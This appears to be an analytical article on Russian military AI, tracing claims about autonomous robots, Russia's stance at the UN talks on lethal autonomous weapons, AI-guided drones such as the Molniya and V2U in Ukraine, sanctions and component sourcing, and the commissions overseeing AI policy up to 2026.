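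Later evidence gives the claim little support. Nine months afterwards, Anisimov said that low autonomy and telling friend from foe were unsolved problems for ground robots everywhere. Kalashnikov's Soratnik reportedly used neural networks but has no known record of service. In February 2019 Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at Kalashnikov's parent company Rostec, said that many weapons under development could select a target themselves. He added that much still depended on the operator, who had to be completely certain of the target before switching to full autonomy. Kalashnikov therefore probably had working recognition software, but there is no sign that it had a weapon the army trusted to make its own decisions.

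On 21 May 2021, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that Russia had begun serial production of combat robots able to fight on their own. He did not name them, and Chatham House records that Russian specialists disagreed about which he meant. The most likely candidate is the Uran-9, because it was in production and the ministry had just announced a unit of them. Nadibaidze writes that it can operate autonomously as well as by remote control, but United24 Media says its autonomous functions are limited and mainly for when the signal fails. These functions had not prevented two long losses of control in Syria. Shoigu's claim about serial production is believable if the numbers were small, but nobody has backed up his claim that the robots can fight on their own.

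### What Russian theorists wanted

Russian military writers had been arguing about how much such machines should be allowed to do, much of it in *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the Defence Ministry's main theoretical journal. Chekinov and Bogdanov, of the General Staff's research centre, wrote there in 2015 that robotic and other new weapons would bring overwhelming superiority, but did not say how many robots it would take. In 2019 Rudyanov and Khrushchev discussed how to build and use autonomous robots. Allik and colleagues cite them in describing a gradual approach, in which each function, such as driving or shooting, gets its own level of autonomy because each poses different problems.

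By 2021 the journal's contributors were stressing different benefits. Burenok expected swarms of drones to paralyse tanks, aircraft and ships while people left the battlefield. Nadibaidze cites a more cautious article by Maslennikov and co-authors, in which AI would help operators make decisions and relieve them of some of the mental load. Writers elsewhere were also divided, and some articles combined both approaches. A 2019 list of requirements for ground robots in the army's journal *Armeyskiy Sbornik* included both remote control by an operator and the ability to complete a mission alone when the situation was unclear.

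Allik and colleagues conclude that most Russian theorists wanted a person to keep the "trigger", but add that it is unclear what this means. A person might approve each shot, or might approve a mission once and let the machine choose targets within it, which would keep a person involved but give up most of the control.

They also suspect that Russia will go further in practice than its theorists say, because radio links fail in towns, commanders want speed, and Russian forces have shown little concern for civilian casualties. The Uran-9 trial supports the point about radio links. An army whose robot loses its link at 500 metres can keep the operator close, give up on the robot or let it act alone. Anisimov wanted secure links, better autonomous navigation and cautious use in the meantime. The failed trial was therefore a reason both to delay combat robots and to make them more autonomous.

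Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, also expect the Russian military to be willing to delegate control to machines. They think it wants machines to replace soldiers rather than assist them, and that its leaders might endorse full autonomy if it became technically feasible. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine's remotely controlled ground robots spare their operators' lives without greatly reducing the number of people needed. An army short of men therefore has a reason to seek autonomy beyond remote control.

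Nadibaidze sees more hesitation. Vitaly Davydov, deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, wanted robots to spare soldiers' lives but said that people would always have to set the robots' tasks and control them. Nikolai Patrushev called for rules on military AI, and Dmitry Medvedev called for restricting some of its uses. Russians also remember Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American attack was false.

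Russian officials have said for years that they want robots both to save lives and to gain military effect. This corrects Allik and colleagues, who attribute the first aim to Western armies and the second to Russia. But public statements about ethics are weak evidence of what commanders would allow in war, because they are easy to make and Nadibaidze relies on open sources. The RAND forecast is conditional on technology that Russia did not have, so the record cannot yet refute it.

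### Russia at the UN talks

Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons. In these talks, Russia has opposed both a ban and new binding rules. Its diplomats argued that such weapons did not yet exist, while Shoigu was telling Russians that factories were producing them. Both statements can be true only if the diplomats and Shoigu meant different things by autonomy.

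Much of this dispute depends on definitions. The Defence Ministry's working definition covers uncrewed equipment that operates remotely, autonomously or both, but it excludes munitions. Read literally, it leaves out a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. At the talks, Russia has insisted on discussing only "fully autonomous" systems, which excludes almost everything that armies now use.

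Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior Foreign Ministry official, restated the position at the UN Disarmament Commission on 13 April 2026. He said existing humanitarian law already covers weapons with AI and needs no revision, and he saw no convincing grounds for new limits or bans. He argued that such weapons can aim more precisely than people and avoid mistakes caused by an operator's physical or mental state, and that hasty rules could hold back civilian robotics. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods.

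Critics reply that precise aim does not help if the machine has chosen the wrong target. The law requires an attacker to make judgements that depend on context, such as whether a person is surrendering or whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. Critics also ask who would be held responsible for an unlawful attack that no person had specifically ordered. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people, and to restrict the rest.

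Russia's point about human error is serious, because tired and frightened soldiers do kill civilians by mistake. But it would justify only weapons proven more reliable than people in comparable conditions, and the Uran-9 and Marker have not been shown to be. The weakest part of Russia's position is letting each state choose the form of human control, because a government could then count switching the weapon on as control.

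Vorontsov wanted the expert group to continue after 2026 under a new mandate. The group works by consensus, so Russia can take part and still block a treaty. He rejected the separate international summits on responsible military AI as exclusive. Russia had also voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, though he said it would attend the follow-up consultations in Geneva that June.

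Russia's AI ethics code places no limits on weapons. It is voluntary and, by its own terms, applies only to civilian AI, so a signatory such as a state arms company could follow it and still build an autonomous weapon. Companies and research organisations signed the code in October 2021, after Putin had raised the idea the previous December.

### Nuclear systems

Writers on Russian military AI often mention two nuclear systems, Perimeter and Poseidon. Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand", is a 1980s Soviet system for ordering a retaliatory strike if an attack has killed the leadership. Its command rockets, once in flight, transmit launch orders to other missiles. According to the best-known accounts, which rest largely on interviews with Soviet veterans, its designers considered a fully automatic version but left the final decision to a small crew in a bunker. How it works today is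 secret, and the idea that AI now runs it is conjecture. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, which Allik and colleagues say would travel thousands of miles autonomously to an enemy coast. It must steer itself for much of the way because radio hardly penetrates seawater, but this does not mean it would choose its target or decide to start a nuclear attack. Whether anyone could recall it after launch is unknown. The Soviet commission was probably involved in Perimeter, because it coordinated all Soviet weapons development, but neither Allik and colleagues nor Nadibaidze connect either system to the present Commission's plans for AI.

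## The war in Ukraine and the turn to AI-guided drones, 2022 to 2026

Few of the robots that Russian officials had promoted before 2022 appeared in the invasion of Ukraine. In September 2022 Edmonds and colleagues, the CNA team behind the 2021 study of Russian AI, reviewed the first months of the war. They noted a lack of combat ground robots and autonomous naval vessels, and only piecemeal use of mine-clearing machines. Russia also had too few long-range attack drones. The team saw signs that it was turning to Iran for them, and took this as evidence of deeper problems at home. Russia's reconnaissance drones had some success in finding targets for the artillery, but Ukrainian defences destroyed many of the drones. Russian soldiers widely used Mavics, small camera drones from the Chinese company DJI. Volunteers delivered the Mavics and taught the soldiers to fly them.

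The team also searched open sources for any Russian use of AI in Ukraine and found none. They added that AI is hard to spot from outside. A drone guided by software can look just like one flown by a person, so the search may have missed some uses. In *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a 2023 study for a defence university in Hamburg, Zysk found reports of AI in the war, including a faked video in which President Zelensky called on Ukrainians to surrender. But she too concluded that Russia had deployed little military AI and that the technology was at an early stage.

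Zysk attributes this partly to corruption, weak protection for inventors and the state's habit of choosing research projects by political criteria. The war made things worse. Sanctions restricted access to chips, the US chipmaker Nvidia suspended sales to Russia, and computer specialists left the country, with more leaving after the mobilisation of September 2022. Annual state funding for civilian AI also fell by roughly three quarters, from 57 billion roubles over four years in the 2019 roadmap to 24.6 billion over seven years in the new roadmap of December 2022. Zysk could not tell whether military funding had fallen too. According to Edmonds and colleagues, the gaps also reflected what the armed forces had chosen to develop first.

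They called the outlook for Russian AI "bleak", which was about right for the big pre-war projects. They also expected the volunteers and their shop-bought drones to have a lasting effect on the Russian military, and that prediction proved more accurate.

The Defence Ministry announced its own AI department in August 2022. Zysk dates the department to 2021, probably because the ministry took the decision then and completed the formalities later. The department was meant to bring together research scattered among the ministry's directorates, institutes and arms companies. Its head, Vasily Yelistratov, wanted a database of useful technologies, and the ministry planned to test the promising ones at ERA, the research centre at Anapa. Edmonds and colleagues thought the department might become central to military AI. It may have done so in classified work, but it has no visible role in the best-documented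 drone projects of the following years.

### Where the drones came from

At the Commission's meeting on 23 April 2025, Putin said that the troops had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, according to the Kremlin transcript. He also said that about 4,000 FPV drones were reaching the front every day. Over a full year, that rate would come to about 1.46 million, nearly the whole 2024 total for all drones, so it probably describes peak deliveries or those in early 2025. Outsiders cannot check his totals, but Putin also admitted that drones were still in short supply, and he had little reason to invent a shortage.

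According to the published remarks, the Commission's members were reviewing progress on earlier instructions, and Putin credited the defence minister and the manufacturers with the work on the shortage. He also asked for more uncrewed boats and for "protected" Russian AI in the systems that commanders use to direct their forces. He said that whoever used AI in war first would have huge advantages. He gave no public target or deadline for AI.

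*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* gives a detailed account of how the drones came about. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, published it in April 2026. The study draws on official documents, leaders' statements and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and uses interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists as a check. These sources give an unusually close view of small workshops, where people discuss their problems online. They show much less about secret state laboratories, so the study may exaggerate how much innovation came from outside them.

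Its main example is the Molniya, a cheap attack drone that civilian engineers and volunteers first assembled in garages. It reached the battlefield by May 2024. According to Russian military bloggers, the state then paid to expand production, and a company called Sudoplatov took charge of it. The simplest version reportedly cost about $300, and a reconnaissance version with better cameras and a satellite link about $5,000. The Lancet, an established attack drone from ZALA Aero, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the newer Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets. These figures show that the army could afford to use the Molniya-2 more freely, but they don't show which drone did more damage because they count launches rather than hits.

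CSIS contrasts this with Kronshtadt, a company that depended on state contracts. In 2021, Kronshtadt presented a large drone that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. No such swarm has appeared in the war, although Russia has been willing to try unfinished weapons there. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

CSIS infers a general pattern in which enthusiasts invent drones and the state pays to mass-produce those that succeed in combat. The evidence is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Of the four drone makers or designs the study examines closely, only the Molniya clearly followed this path. ZALA Aero was already an established firm with links to Kalashnikov, and its advantage came from selling to civilian customers as well as the army. Hundreds of other garage projects never received state support. But the pattern also appears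 in the training of drone operators, and in August 2025 Kalashnikov agreed with Project Archangel, a volunteer network, to pick independent designs for mass production. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said that he is fully satisfied with "garage-level" development. Outsiders therefore seem to have become an important source of new drones, though not necessarily the main one.

This was nearly the reverse of the 2014 robotics plans, in which the ministry set out what it wanted years ahead. The Commission later acknowledged the change. In Perm in September 2025, Putin thanked small businesses and technology companies, which he called the "people's defence industry", for helping to create weapons, according to the President of Russia transcript.

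### What the components show about sanctions

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign electronics found in Russian weapons, with more than 5,350 entries by January 2026. CSIS selected the drone parts that could support AI: processors to run the software, memory to hold it and sensors to supply it with data. It then sorted the resulting 705 components by the country where each maker is headquartered.

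| Component | Number | Share of US companies | Other shares reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | Just under 57% | Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands about 8% |
| Memory | 122 | About 69% | None |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% | China about 16%, Japan just over 15%, Netherlands just under 14% |

US companies account for about 56 percent of the parts and Chinese companies for less than 9 percent. These figures understate China's importance to Russia's drones because they reflect where each company has its headquarters, not where the part was made, who sold it or how it reached Russia. A chip designed by an American company can pass through several dealers before a Russian factory buys it in Hong Kong. CSIS describes China as the main channel for restricted electronics since 2022, as direct exports from Western countries fell sharply and shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. Reports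 in 2024 put India second, with deliveries that included servers containing Nvidia chips.

The study also counts every processor that could run AI software, whether or not it did so in the drone. Its shares are based on database entries rather than the number of drones that carry each part, and some parts may have left the West before the sanctions. Ukraine compiled the database and wants tighter export controls, but it would gain little by listing parts that other governments could check for and not find.

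Even so, the count is good evidence that sanctions have not cut Russia off from these parts. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but Ukrainian specialists have since found its small AI computers in several Russian drones. Most of the parts are mass-produced commercial electronics that dealers can resell many times, so a ban on direct sales does little unless governments also pursue the resellers. The sanctions may well have made the parts more expensive and slower to arrive, but the count cannot measure this because it includes only parts that got through.

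It also shows that Russia is far from self-sufficient in drones. Russia might replace foreign airframes or motors fairly soon, but it has no obvious domestic substitute for the small processors in its AI-guided drones.

### How a drone chooses a target

With most of the AI in these drones, a person still chooses the target. The operator of a Molniya picks a target on the screen and locks on to it, and the software steers the last stretch of the flight even if jamming cuts the link. The software follows a moving shape without distinguishing a tank from a tractor. A Lancet operator described switching on a similar aid for the final approach. ZALA Aero has also promoted strikes on fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage for CSIS thought a person had probably flown the attacking drone all the way.

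This kind of software partly solves the problem that had crippled the Uran-9 in Syria, because it lets a drone finish what a person has already ordered when the radio fails.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used the V2U attack drone in combat as a fully autonomous weapon, one that searches for and selects targets itself. The best evidence is that V2Us the Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have controlled them after launch. Those recovered in June and July had modems for the mobile-phone network, through which an operator could have sent commands.

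This alone does not show that the drone chose its targets, since older cruise missiles also fly without an operator, to a preset location. But Ukrainian specialists also found a computer powerful enough to interpret camera images in flight, with a program trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and signs of human activity. A drone with this program and no radio can find and attack a target that nobody had selected before takeoff. People still choose the area and the kinds of object it looks for, but not the particular vehicle or person it strikes.

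CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. This is the most alarming claim in the study but also one of the less certain, because an operator may have redirected the group. The attack happened months before the drones without modems were found, and the V2Us recovered just afterwards still had a link. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by painted markings on their wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from their appearance and behaviour.

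All of this comes from Ukrainian investigators, and Ukraine is a party to the war. But the investigators had wreckage to examine, and the absence of a radio is easy to verify. The claim of full autonomy is therefore much better supported than Sergei Shoigu's 2021 announcement of robots able to fight on their own, and it applies to a crude, inexpensive drone that no minister had advertised.

According to CSIS, the V2U's software relies on contrast, shape and movement and does not understand what it sees. This endangers civilians, because such a program might reliably recognise a lorry but be unable to tell whether it carries ammunition or bread. CSIS writes that Russia has continued to refine the drone's use despite civilian casualties. It gives no figure for how many V2Us Russia has launched, so the case does not prove that Russian drones in general now choose their own targets.

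In December 2025 Belousov told the Defence Ministry's board that deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year and would grow steeply in 2026, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). The term "target acquisition" leaves open whether the drone finds a target by itself or holds on to one the operator has selected, as a Molniya does.

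### Command software and the drone forces

The ministry had been trying to automate command for much longer. Zysk cites reports that the National Defence Control Centre, which has coordinated the forces from Moscow since 2014, uses AI to sort information and support decisions. The ministry's larger goal was a single network linking sensors, commanders and weapons at every level. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes two decades of work on this network, including extensive technical standards and a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, which the ministry adopted for command systems in 2013.

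This produced little at the front. A tactical command system was used in exercises in 2016 and had reached production by 2018, but units reported unreliable links and poor resistance to jamming. CSIS blames organisation more than technology. State institutes that were good at designing missiles worked too slowly for software, and they gathered users' requirements partly through paper questionnaires.

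Volunteers filled this gap too, with Glaz/Groza, a program that turns drone footage into coordinates for the artillery. According to CSIS, it cuts the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. The program matters because, according to a senior officer in the drone forces, uncrewed aircraft now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions.

In August 2025 Belousov announced Svod, a system meant to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield. Developers had worked on it since 2024, and the ministry planned trials with troops that autumn. CSIS could not establish whether Svod was new or a renamed version of an earlier failed system. It suggests judging Svod by whether Russian units start to react faster, which is sensible because announcements have been a poor guide to Russian command systems.

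AI in these systems is supposed to advise the commander, who keeps the formal authority to decide. The Russian military considers its image and sound recognition fairly mature, at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. It rates its language software, which commanders would need for reports and orders, at only 1 to 3. Russian developers therefore adapt freely downloadable foreign models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen and run them on closed military networks. Using closed networks fits Putin's call for "protected" AI, but relying on foreign models hardly fits his call for domestic AI.

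The ministry was more successful in copying the volunteers' training. In August 2024 it set up Rubikon, a centre that fights with drones and teaches other units to do so. It was modelled partly on Project Archangel, which had opened training centres in about 20 cities, and it absorbed experienced volunteer units. Ukrainian soldiers reported that Russian tactics suddenly improved where Rubikon appeared, with attacks on antennas, supply routes and drone crews' equipment. Belousov announced a separate branch for unmanned systems in December 2024, and the ministry formally established it in 2025 with Rubikon as its leading formation. CSIS argues that this training affected drone performance more than the hardware did, but its study does not measure the two effects separately.

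### The armament programme for 2027 to 2036

The Commission's main work in these years was a new State Armament Programme. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the programme introduce AI and other advanced technology on a large scale. The draft and its funding were on the agenda at the Perm meeting that September. Putin said there that arms factories were working at full load, but he also asked them to plan more civilian production, which will compete with arms production for the same workshops.

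By late December 2025 the programme's parameters were ready for endorsement, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025). The Kremlin's list of priorities began with strategic nuclear forces, space systems and air defence. Uncrewed and robotic systems came after communications and electronic warfare. AI was to be used widely across the programme and was not listed as a separate item.

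Nine months later, on 18 September 2026, the Commission was still discussing a draft, along with the linked programme for developing the arms industry, according to Sputnik's *Russian Military Must Be Ready to Respond Quickly to Potential External Threats* (2026). Putin said that the main directions were settled. RIA Novosti reported that he promised special attention to a wide range of uncrewed robotic systems and to precision weapons, and said that work on AI and digital technology would continue as the state carried out the programmes.

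There seems to have been no announcement since then that Putin has approved the programme, though he could sign a secret document without one. The programme is due to start in January 2027. Disputes over money delayed the previous programme, and the attention in Perm to resources suggests that money was a problem again, though nobody has said so publicly.

The public priorities give AI a more prominent place than earlier programmes did, but they don't specify a share of spending, a number of weapons or a date. They are much vaguer than the old goal of making 30 percent of equipment robotic, which was specific enough for outsiders to tell when the ministry missed it.

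### A second presidential commission

Civilian AI policy developed separately. Putin updated the national AI strategy in February 2024. Its targets for 2030 include raising the country's computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) and the number of new AI specialists a year from about 3,000 to 15,500. According to CSIS, the strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and focuses on applying AI rather than competing with them at the frontier. This is realistic for a country short of chips, and drones need only small models in any case.

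In November 2025 Putin complained that existing working groups lacked the administrative power to spread AI through the economy. On 26 February 2026 he signed Decree 116, which created a presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. The commission deals with Russian language models, computing centres, electronic components, the energy supply for all of these, and the law. Its members include senior economic officials and representatives of companies such as Yandex, the Russian search company. The defence minister and the director of the FSB, the domestic security service, are also members.

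CSIS interprets this membership as a sign that security bodies will help shape all large AI projects. That is likely, though the history of the Military-Industrial Commission shows that a seat on a commission is weak evidence of influence. The new commission's power over weapons may also be limited, because a draft AI law that the government published in March 2026 exempts defence and security. Any civilian rules the new commission promotes would therefore probably not bind the army.

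The presidential AI commission now leads on national AI policy and on the computing power and components that civilian and military developers both need. The Defence Ministry leads on military AI in practice. It has the AI department, Rubikon, the drone branch and Svod, and it decides which drones the troops need. The Military-Industrial Commission coordinates the ministry and the factories on the armament programme and follows up on the president's production orders. The head of its Board, Denis Manturov, deals with AI mainly through industry. In October 2026 he credited digital tools and AI in arms factories with raising output and improving weapons, according to Vedomosti's *Мантуров связал улучшение вооружений для спецоперации с цифровизацией и ИИ* (2026).

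The defence minister sits on both commissions and Putin has authority over both, so Putin would probably settle a dispute between them. The most likely dispute is over chips, because the AI commission needs them for data centres, the arms industry needs them for drones, and Russia has to import most of both kinds.
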